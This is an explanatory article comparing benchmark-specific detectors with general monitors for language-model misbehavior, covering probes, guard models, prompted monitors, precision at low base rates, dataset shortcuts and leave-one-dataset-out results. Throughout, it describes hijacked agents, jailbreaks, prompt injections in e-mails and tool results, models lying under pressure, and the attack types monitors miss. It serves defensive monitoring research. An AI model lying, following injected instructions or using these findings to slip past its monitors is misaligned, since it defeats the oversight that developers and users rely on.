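# Benchmark-specific detectors versus a single general monitor for AI misbehavior

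## What is a benchmark-specific detector, and what is a general monitor?

AI developers often run a second system, called a detector, alongside a language model to catch misbehavior. The detector takes a user's input, the model's output or a record of the model's actions, and scores how likely it is to contain misbehavior. A benchmark-specific detector is trained, tuned or selected for a single dataset or a single kind of misbehavior. A general monitor is one detector that has to cover every kind of misbehavior in a deployment, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Researchers mostly build and test detectors on particular datasets, but companies have to deal with any misbehavior that occurs in their products.

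Suppose a team is about to release an assistant that answers questions and also works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as e-mail or a web browser. The team has three labelled datasets. The first contains lies and resembles MASK, a dataset in which one prompt establishes what a model believes and another pressures it to say the opposite. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses MASK for testing. The second contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, mixed with harmless prompts. The third contains runs of hijacked agents, in which an agent reads instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or an e-mail and starts working for the attacker. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a public dataset of this kind, with 12,536 synthetic runs, including 5,536 hijacks.

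The team can train three classifiers or look for one that does all three jobs. The labels apply to answers in the lie data, prompts in the jailbreak data, and whole sequences of tool calls in the agent data. A single detector would have to accept all three kinds of input and score them on one scale.

### Four kinds of detector

A probe reads the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a linear probe, as one of the designs tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe multiplies each token's activation vector, taken from one layer near the middle of the model, by a learned set of weights and averages the results into one number. Training finds the weights that best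 separate labelled attacks from labelled harmless prompts. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. However, a few dangerous sentences in a very long prompt hardly change the average. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) addresses this by training on the average but scoring new prompts by the highest value of a running average.

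Guard models are text classifiers that developers make by further training a pretrained language model on prompts, responses or whole conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained the guard model in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* on 85,164 conversations, and it returns a probability that a conversation is unsafe. Developers usually define "unsafe" before training with a harm taxonomy, a list of categories and their definitions. Some newer guard models instead take the rules as part of the input, and the benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) tests this approach with policies of increasing difficulty.

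A prompted monitor also reads text, but it is a general-purpose language model given written instructions about what to look for, with no training for the job. In Meta's AlignmentCheck, for instance, a language model receives the original request and a list of the agent's actions, then judges whether the latest action serves some purpose other than the user's. A positive answer at any step flags the run. Tests of a prompted monitor can still be unfair, even though it isn't trained for the task. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that Meta had already evaluated this prompt on one of the paper's two benchmarks, so its result there may be optimistic. Prompted monitors can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running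 the service.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of misbehavior. Its developers fit it to normal, safe traffic, and it scores how far a new case departs from that traffic. Feng and colleagues tried several, including one that uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new one. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new conversation's activations are from the average for safe conversations, scaled by how much safe activations vary in each direction. Both scores measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, and many unfamiliar conversations are harmless.

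A detector's type does not determine how broad a range of misbehavior it covers. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes, separately trained classifiers and a prompted model on a single threat, requests for information about biological weapons, so all of the detectors in that test were specialized. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) compares guard models, prompted models and a probe on another narrow task, predicting from an agent's innocent-looking early steps whether the run will end in something unethical. Prompted monitors are well suited to general use because changing their target takes only a new instruction, but a monitor prompted to look for cyberattacks is also specialized.

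### From one detector per dataset to one for everything

The narrowest approach is to train a classifier on each dataset and use it only for cases of that sort. Such classifiers can be very accurate. For each of ten deception datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%, and the results were nearly perfect on nine of the ten. A slightly broader design has one detector per kind of misbehavior. The probes that Kramár and colleagues trained for Gemini are an example, because their training data came from several sources (short attack prompts, longer conversations, and harmless requests that look like attacks) but all concerned cyber misuse. A team with several specialized detectors can run all of them on every case or use a router, a component that decides which detector should judge a given case.

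Pooling datasets makes it possible to train a single classifier, but their categories and label formats differ. *Shieldstral* (2026) handles this by turning every label into the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The same text can then appear several times with different questions and answers. This conversion put about 54.1 million training samples into one format. The classifier's score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no", and a score of one half or more counts as a violation.

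In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) instead combine data in several formats. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases from public datasets as prompts, responses, conversations, records of one agent's actions and records of several agents working together, then trained one small guard model to give the same verdict on every version of a case. This is close to what the team with three datasets would need.

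At the broad end there is no training set. The team writes one instruction for a capable language model and sends it everything.

One argument for specialized detectors is that "misbehavior" is too broad a target. A lie told under social pressure and a deliberately poor performance on a test may have little in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should define the threats they care about and deploy a matching probe for each. A narrow detector can also learn to distinguish misbehavior from similar but legitimate activity in its own domain. In cybersecurity, Kramár and colleagues note that attack requests look very much like valuable defensive work, so the training data has to include many such near misses to keep the detector from blocking defenders. Separate detectors can also have different tolerances for error. According to *Evaluating Deception,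 Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), for example, more false alarms may be acceptable when they trigger a callback before a large money transfer than when they block routine calls.

The first argument for a single monitor is that it can catch failures the team did not foresee. Three classifiers cover the three problems for which somebody collected data, and Feng and colleagues argue that there will always be surprising failures that the training data missed. A single monitor also means one threshold to set and one system to update when the product changes. Pham and colleagues complain that guard models built for a single format fail on the others and leave practitioners with "a zoo of guardrails" to combine. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that frontier language models with a simple prompt outscored every specialized product in its tests, and attributes this to the models'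 general capabilities. If so, a general monitor gets better whenever its underlying model does.

### Scores, thresholds and rare misbehavior

A detector gives each case a score and flags those at or above a threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and some other papers report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so comparing these designs requires both figures.

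Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. It matters most to whoever has to read the alerts, and unlike the other two it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad before any detector has looked. Take 10,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, and a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It flags 80 of the 100 bad sessions. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good ones, which is 495. Of 575 alerts, then, 80 are real, a precision of about 14%. In general, with base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F,

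precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

The same detector looks very different on a balanced test set:

| Bad sessions in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

For half of its alerts to be real at a base rate of 1%, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.8% without losing any recall. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems in computer security. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* includes a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one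 in a thousand is.

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacked, one of their own detectors would have a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on which harmless runs were included, and was 0.117 with only ordinary runs and 0.039 with runs designed to look suspicious.

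That detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It needs no threshold and does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets. Most comparisons in this field use it. For the same reasons, a team cannot use it to predict how many alerts to expect. It also gives weight to thresholds that no one would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end. Feng and colleagues report recall at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

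### Reading a transfer matrix

Transfer is a detector's performance on a dataset that played no part in its training or tuning. Researchers usually lay it out as a matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Here is one for the team's three datasets, with invented AUROC values:

| Trained on | Tested on lies | Tested on jailbreaks | Tested on hijacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
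| Lies | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Hijacked runs | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Nothing (prompted monitor) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The scores on the diagonal, which range from 0.97 to 0.99, show how well each specialist does on new examples from its own dataset. A paper about a single dataset would report these scores. The six cells off the diagonal measure transfer to other datasets, and they average 0.60 in this example. Each row shows how well one detector works on the other datasets, and each column shows how well the other detectors work on one dataset. Here, neither of the other two detectors works well on the lie data.

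Every cell in the "all three" row tests the classifier on a dataset it trained on, so the drop of only a point or two doesn't show how well a general monitor would detect new kinds of misbehavior. To measure that, the team would need a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out. Every cell in the prompted monitor's row does measure transfer, as long as nobody adjusted the prompt while looking at these datasets.

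Real matrices are often asymmetric, so swapping the training and test sets changes the score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports one kind of probe that reached an AUROC of 0.702 when trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat, two datasets of unsafe content, and 0.855 in the opposite direction. The average, about 0.78, hides this difference. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found the same asymmetry in a matrix whose rows and columns are the language models that produced the text. Its highest value, 0.95, came from training on one Qwen model and testing on a larger one from the same family, so a high off-diagonal score may only mean that the two sources are closely related.

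A cell can also hide a change in the type of error. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors over twelve train-test pairs, and the new method is 1.59 percentage points more accurate on average. Its mean false positive rate is lower (33% versus 47%), but it misses more attacks (26% versus 17%), so whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is. Lie detectors have a related problem. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on MASK and applied to DolusChat, another dataset of lies, could still catch 90% of the lies told by Qwen models, but only at a threshold that also flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers.

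## Why does a near-perfect detector fail on another benchmark?

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.99 on its own test data without having learned to recognize misbehavior, because it can rely on any feature that separates the good cases from the bad ones in that data. A feature that does this without being part of the misbehavior is a dataset shortcut. Pooled training data contains many shortcuts because safety datasets come from different sources, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text.

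### How a pooled dataset gives away its labels

Suppose a team pools three datasets of 1,000 prompts each. The first contains only jailbreaks, all of which open with a role-play template. The second contains only harmless office e-mails, each with a subject line. The third has 500 attacks and 500 harmless questions, all written as short, plain chat messages.

Suppose a classifier ignores what the prompts ask for. It gives a score of 1 to anything with a role-play template, 0 to anything with a subject line and 0.5 to everything else. AUROC compares every attack with every harmless prompt, which makes 1,500 × 1,500 = 2,250,000 pairs. The classifier ranks 2,000,000 of them correctly. In the other 250,000, both prompts come from the third dataset and get the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 2,125,000 / 2,250,000, or about 0.94. On the third dataset alone, where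 attacks and harmless prompts look alike, it is 0.5, no better than chance.

A real classifier would also learn something from the third dataset. If it ranked those prompts with a mediocre AUROC of 0.80, the pooled AUROC would rise to 0.98. A random split into training and test data would not reveal the problem, because both parts would contain the same three formats in the same proportions.

A leave-one-dataset-out test would show that the pooled classifier relies on dataset-specific rules rather than working as a general monitor. If the third dataset is left out, the classifier trains only on templates and e-mails, learns nothing about plain chat messages, and scores at chance on them. If the e-mails are left out, it never learns to treat a subject line as a sign of harmlessness and has to classify office mail using features learned from the other two datasets. When trained on all three,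 it in effect identifies which dataset an input comes from and applies a separate rule for each. For two of the datasets, that rule gives every input the same label.

Large real-world collections can have this structure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, comes with a corpus of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. The less those two lists of sources overlap, the easier it is to predict a prompt's label from its source. The corpus records each prompt's source, so anyone training on it can leave out whole sources.

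### The same problem in image recognition

Computer vision researchers met this problem long before anyone was monitoring language models. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. This was partly because some datasets had more street scenes and others more single objects. But the classifier could also identify the source of cropped pictures of cars, with 61% accuracy over five datasets against 20% by chance. Such differences also hurt car classifiers. Their average precision, a measure of how well they rank pictures with cars above the rest, fell from 53.4% on pictures from their training dataset to 27.5% on pictures from other datasets.

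Torralba and Efros also pointed out that a dataset defines an object partly by the pictures that don't contain it. When they tested detectors against pictures without the object from all their datasets instead of just one, performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets. A misbehavior detector similarly depends on which harmless prompts its developers happened to collect.

*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) proposed an early remedy, a model with one set of weights for the peculiarities of each dataset and another common to all. The problem persisted as datasets grew larger and more varied. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated an earlier test in which a model must name the dataset an image came from. With three huge collections of web images, networks reached 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. As a control, Liu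 and He split a single dataset at random into pretend datasets. The networks could then only memorize individual pictures, so their success on the real datasets came from actual differences between those datasets.

Later work on detectors draws on the general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differs systematically. In one of its examples, a classifier found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. A detector trained on a pooled safety corpus can likewise learn to recognize which dataset an example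 comes from and combine that with how common attacks are in that dataset.

### What probes learn from one pair of datasets

The simplest way to train a probe for harmful requests is to use one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this with seven models and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, then tested the probes on new ones. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained to separate the harmful Forbidden Questions from the harmless instructions in Alpaca, scored 99.4% on held-out prompts from those datasets. It caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. It was right on 89.8% of Dolly, another harmless dataset, so it was labeling nearly everything new as harmless. One plausible reason is that the harmful training set consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench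 both consist largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the training data by grammar alone.

Two further experiments support that kind of explanation. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on the same kinds of dataset pairs, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy went back up to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had been reacting to the prompts' phrasing. They also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

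When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the underlying models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets. The information was available in the models, but the probe could fit its training data without using it. These probes are close to a worst case, though, because they were trained on at most 500 prompts per dataset, and no harmless prompt in training resembled an attack.

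*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found many public safety datasets whose labels a classifier could predict from the words alone. On some, a probe was near its best possible score after training on 32 labelled examples. A near-perfect score on a dataset like that is weak evidence that the detector works.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Adding more datasets should help, since a quirk of one dataset is less likely to predict the label across all of them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that the model reads while it works. Two datasets share a system prompt and a purpose, so Fomin merged them for the main test, leaving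 17. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless, and six are mixed.

The detector is a linear probe that reads the model's last layer at the final token of the user's message. Fomin evaluated it in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the samples, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The leave-one-dataset-out test trains 17 probes, each on 16 datasets, and tests each probe on the remaining one. AUROC can't be computed for a dataset that contains only good or only bad cases, so Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes to compute the overall AUROC.

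On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under the leave-one-dataset-out test, which means it ranked about 22 times as many pairs of positive and negative examples wrongly (8.8% instead of 0.4%). AUROC fell by 8.4 points on this model, 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for all four models, so they gave no indication that the Qwen probes would transfer so much worse.

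Six datasets have official test sets, so each allows a comparison. The accuracies below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Seen in training | Left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Password extraction only | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
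| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless e-mails only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Instruction overrides, with harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Context manipulation, with harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron data contains no attacks, so every error on it is a false alarm. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the e-mails when it had trained on others from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had not. Without Enron, most of the e-mails left in training were probably attacks. Among the remaining datasets, LLMail consists entirely of e-mails with injected instructions, and BIPIA, which plants instructions in e-mails, code and tables, is 95% malicious. A company that installed this probe on its office e-mail could see a false alarm rate of around 17%.

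The single-class datasets do not account for the whole gap. Fomin still found a weighted accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA, which is almost all attacks. Overlap between datasets doesn't explain the gap. About 10.5% of the samples had exact duplicates in other datasets, but all of those were harmless prompts, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

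Some of the drop in the pooled AUROC may come from differences in score scale between probes. The calculation ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes against one another, and a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The best threshold varied widely, from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav. This variation is also a practical problem, because a general monitor is supposed to need only one threshold, and a team can't determine the best one in advance for traffic it hasn't seen.

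Knowing the type of attack did not help much in predicting which datasets the probe would do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second when each was left out. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the results that tools return, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught 0%. Including one dataset can also raise accuracy on a related one. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

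### Features that depend on one dataset

To test whether the probes could be using shortcuts, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. This classifier read its input through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token. Each feature is meant to represent one recognizable concept. With raw activations as input, accuracy was 89.1%.

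This result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it. Datasets about office mail and password games differ in subject, so any good representation of text should distinguish them. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) criticizes a similar inference in image research, where some work has treated high accuracy at identifying which dataset an image came from as direct evidence of semantic bias, meaning bias in what the images show.

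Fomin's retention metric looks at the detector itself. The probe gives each feature a weight, and the metric measures how much of that weight survives when a dataset disappears from the training data:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and retraining with one dataset left out at a time gives weights of 1.9, 1.6 and 0.06. Dividing these by 2.0 gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.03, and the feature's retention is the lowest ratio, 0.03. Fomin found a real feature with this retention. It fired much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, but lost nearly all its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. A negative retention means that the feature counts toward "attack" when the dataset is included and toward "harmless" when it is left out.

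Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. Of the 14 on Llama, eight were pure dataset shortcuts, which fire about as often on attacks as on harmless prompts and mainly indicate the source, such as the formatting of Enron e-mails. The other six were context-dependent. These appear in several datasets and separate attacks from harmless prompts in the pool, but only because of which datasets the pool includes. Checking how often a feature fires on each class would miss context-dependent shortcuts.

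These percentages depend on the cutoff. On Llama, the figure is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The division into two kinds is even less stable. A slightly different definition of "about as often" changes the split from eight and six to three and eleven.

A better cutoff would not fix another weakness of the metric, which is that a feature that detects a real type of attack will lose its weight if only one dataset contains that attack. Mosscap supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the corpus, and it accounted for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset. Some of those features may be legitimate signs of password extraction that the probe did not learn from the other datasets because they contained so few examples.

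### Why the standard remedies did not help

Domain generalization methods are machine learning techniques for making classifiers work across data sources. Fomin tried seven of them and measured how each changed accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
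| Weight samples by one over the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these changes in accuracy comes close to the headline gap of 8.4 points, although the comparison is loose because that gap is in AUROC. The first remedy raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that reliably improved the average.

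Weighting fails because it doesn't change which features predict the label. In the example with three datasets, a team could count each e-mail ten times, and a subject line would still be a perfect sign of a harmless prompt. Hiding the source removes too much. The role-play jailbreaks are all attacks and the e-mails are all harmless, so a method that removes everything distinguishing the two datasets also removes everything that distinguishes attacks from harmless text.

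The experiment with 16 directions suggests that something like this happens in real activations. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, deleted the 16 directions it relied on most, and retrained the detector. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions instead, in ten separate trials, changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from those particular directions. They also held 9.2% of the norm of the original detector's weight vector, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The detector apparently needs some of the same information that reveals the source. Fomin describes the results as consistent with a partial overlap, but not as proof that the two are causally entangled.

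Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 from the Llama detector barely changed its average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets (0.867 before, 0.866 after). The remaining features seem to carry enough of the same information to replace them. A new dataset can also be difficult because its attacks are unlike any in the training data, and even a detector with no shortcuts would do worse on it. The rewriting experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that shortcuts do damage, since they changed a prompt's meaning but kept its form. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap in a large pooled corpus comes from shortcuts and how much from new attacks.

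Another approach is to change the data. Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first prompt asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the second asks the same about stage money. In the jailbreak pairs, both examples use the same template, so the template doesn't reveal the label. This makes the task much harder. On pairs of true and false statements, probes trained with few labels performed near chance, and even with a million labels the AUROC ranged from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.94 on the largest.

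Minimal pairs can still contain surface cues that reveal the label. In the statements about people's given names, a true answer often resembles the full name in the question (Genichi Kawakami's given name is Gen'ichi), and a classifier could reach 0.85 using spelling cues like this. Wu and Wei also tested their probes on new pairs built the same way, so their results don't measure how well a probe trained on minimal pairs would transfer to another benchmark.

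### How the probe compares with released guard models

A probe could still be better than the alternatives even if it does worse on unseen datasets. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two of Meta's released detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with a prompted monitor that used Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives recall for each type of attack. For each competitor, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the competitor's false positive rate on the five harmless datasets. The probe never trained on the dataset being tested.

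| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted monitor | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
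| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At a false positive rate of 3% or more, the probe leads on everything except harmful requests, Llama Guard's specialty. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 catches far more jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts than the probe, so the claim in the paper's summary that the probe leads on indirect injections at matched rates doesn't hold there. A low false positive rate matters most when attacks are rare, because false alarms can then easily outnumber real ones.

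The comparison is not quite even. Fomin could keep a dataset out of the probe's training but not out of the released models' training, which may have included some of these tests or similar data. However, the probe can score InjecAgent, whose records contain tool descriptions that neither of Meta's detectors accepts.

The prompted monitor needed no training data, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. Across four versions of it, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The version with the highest recall, which told the model to act as a security analyst, also flagged 40.6% of the harmless prompts in OpenOrca. With three worked examples in the prompt, the monitor caught 46.0% of the injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. The monitor was an eight-billion-parameter model, which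 is a weak judge by current standards, so these figures are little evidence of how a frontier model would perform.

Two specialized injection detectors also did poorly. ProtectAI's caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8% of indirect injections and no harmful requests, while Deepset's caught almost everything but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's zero on harmful requests is partly due to conflicting labels, since a plain request for something dangerous contains no injection.

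### What the leave-one-dataset-out test does not measure

Leaving out a dataset simulates one kind of change, from a familiar collection of prompts to an unfamiliar one whose attacks are fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker changes a blocked prompt and tries again, and Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap may still be easy to defeat this way. Detectors therefore need adversarial testing as well.

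The 17 public datasets are also not a sample of real traffic. If they share collection methods, the test will be too easy and will understate the drop in deployment, but it may overstate the drop if they are stranger than what users send. Developers can also spoil the test by making choices based on its results. For the multi-model comparison, Fomin picked the layer of each model with the best average score on the left-out datasets, so those scores may be slightly optimistic.

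The choice of datasets therefore matters as much as the procedure. Fomin recommends collections that differ in both attack type and format, and suggests training a classifier to predict which dataset each example came from before trusting any pooled result. Each round of the test takes minutes for a linear probe, but if a guard model needs expensive fine-tuning, training a new copy for every dataset left out could cost more than a team will spend.

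## Do datasets agree on what counts as harmful?

A detector can also do badly on a new benchmark because the benchmark's labellers defined harm differently from the people who labelled its training data. Suppose a team trains a detector on data in which swearing counts as unsafe and tests it on data in which swearing is fine. The detector will flag friendly messages that contain swear words, even if it has learned its training labels perfectly. These errors come from the mismatch in labels rather than from a defect in the detector, such as reliance on a dataset shortcut, so relabelling the test set to match the training definition would remove them.

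A detector's errors on a new dataset can come from a different definition of harm or from the detector itself, and a transfer score doesn't separate the two. To separate them, a team can have annotators relabel the cases the detector got wrong, using the definitions behind its training data. If the detector gets 100 cases wrong and the annotators agree with it on 60, then 60 errors come from the difference in definitions and 40 from the detector.

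### Where harm taxonomies draw the line

The harm taxonomies in use today differ in size and content, although several have categories in common. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) started with such shared categories, including those from the taxonomies of Llama Guard and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It presents a detailed taxonomy and 34,248 samples labelled with it.

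| Taxonomy or dataset | Categories | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core, 9 finer | Includes profanity and confessions of crimes; has a separate label for unclear cases |
| MLCommons hazards | 13 | Llama Guard 3 follows this list |
| Llama Guard, first version | 6 | Meta has not released the training data |
| WildGuardMix, used to train WildGuard | None labelled by humans | Mainly a safe/unsafe label |
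| BeaverTails | 14 | Broadly similar to Aegis 2.0 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset | 8 | Covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm |

Profanity and crime are two categories with unclear boundaries. A string of obscenities about a broken printer would probably count as unsafe under Aegis 2.0, but it fits none of OpenAI's eight categories. Aegis 2.0 also puts confessions in the same category as criminal planning, because a user might tell a chatbot about a crime and a warning could prevent further harm. A message in which a user admits to shoplifting years ago and asks for no help therefore falls under an unsafe category in Aegis 2.0 but not in OpenAI's dataset.

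Advice is even harder to categorize. For one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues wrote a policy against personalized financial advice. Telling someone to put everything into technology stocks violates that policy but none of the 12 core categories of Aegis 2.0. It might fall under "unauthorized advice", one of nine finer categories that the researchers added after annotators kept finding harms outside the core list.

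Two datasets can also disagree because their labels apply to different things. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 labelled whole conversations. If a user asks how to mail a bomb and the assistant refuses, the conversation is unsafe even though the assistant's reply is harmless. A detector trained on conversation labels would flag the refusal, which would be a false alarm on a benchmark that labels only responses.

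### What one ambiguous label does to the training data

Annotators often can't tell whether a text is harmful without more context. Aegis 2.0 labels such cases "Needs Caution". Its annotation guidelines give the example of someone exclaiming that the other person obviously wants to hurt them, which could be a joke, a line from a story or a cry for help.

Most detectors need a yes/no label for training, so a developer has to decide what Needs Caution means. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the answer should depend on the product, since players of a game may tolerate dark humor that business users would not. Of the 29,048 samples with human labels, a majority vote put 10,196 in Safe, 15,012 in Unsafe and 3,840 in Needs Caution. The two possible decisions produce quite different training sets:

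| Needs Caution becomes | Safe samples | Unsafe samples | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 14,036 | 15,012 | 51.7% |
| Unsafe | 10,196 | 18,852 | 64.9% |

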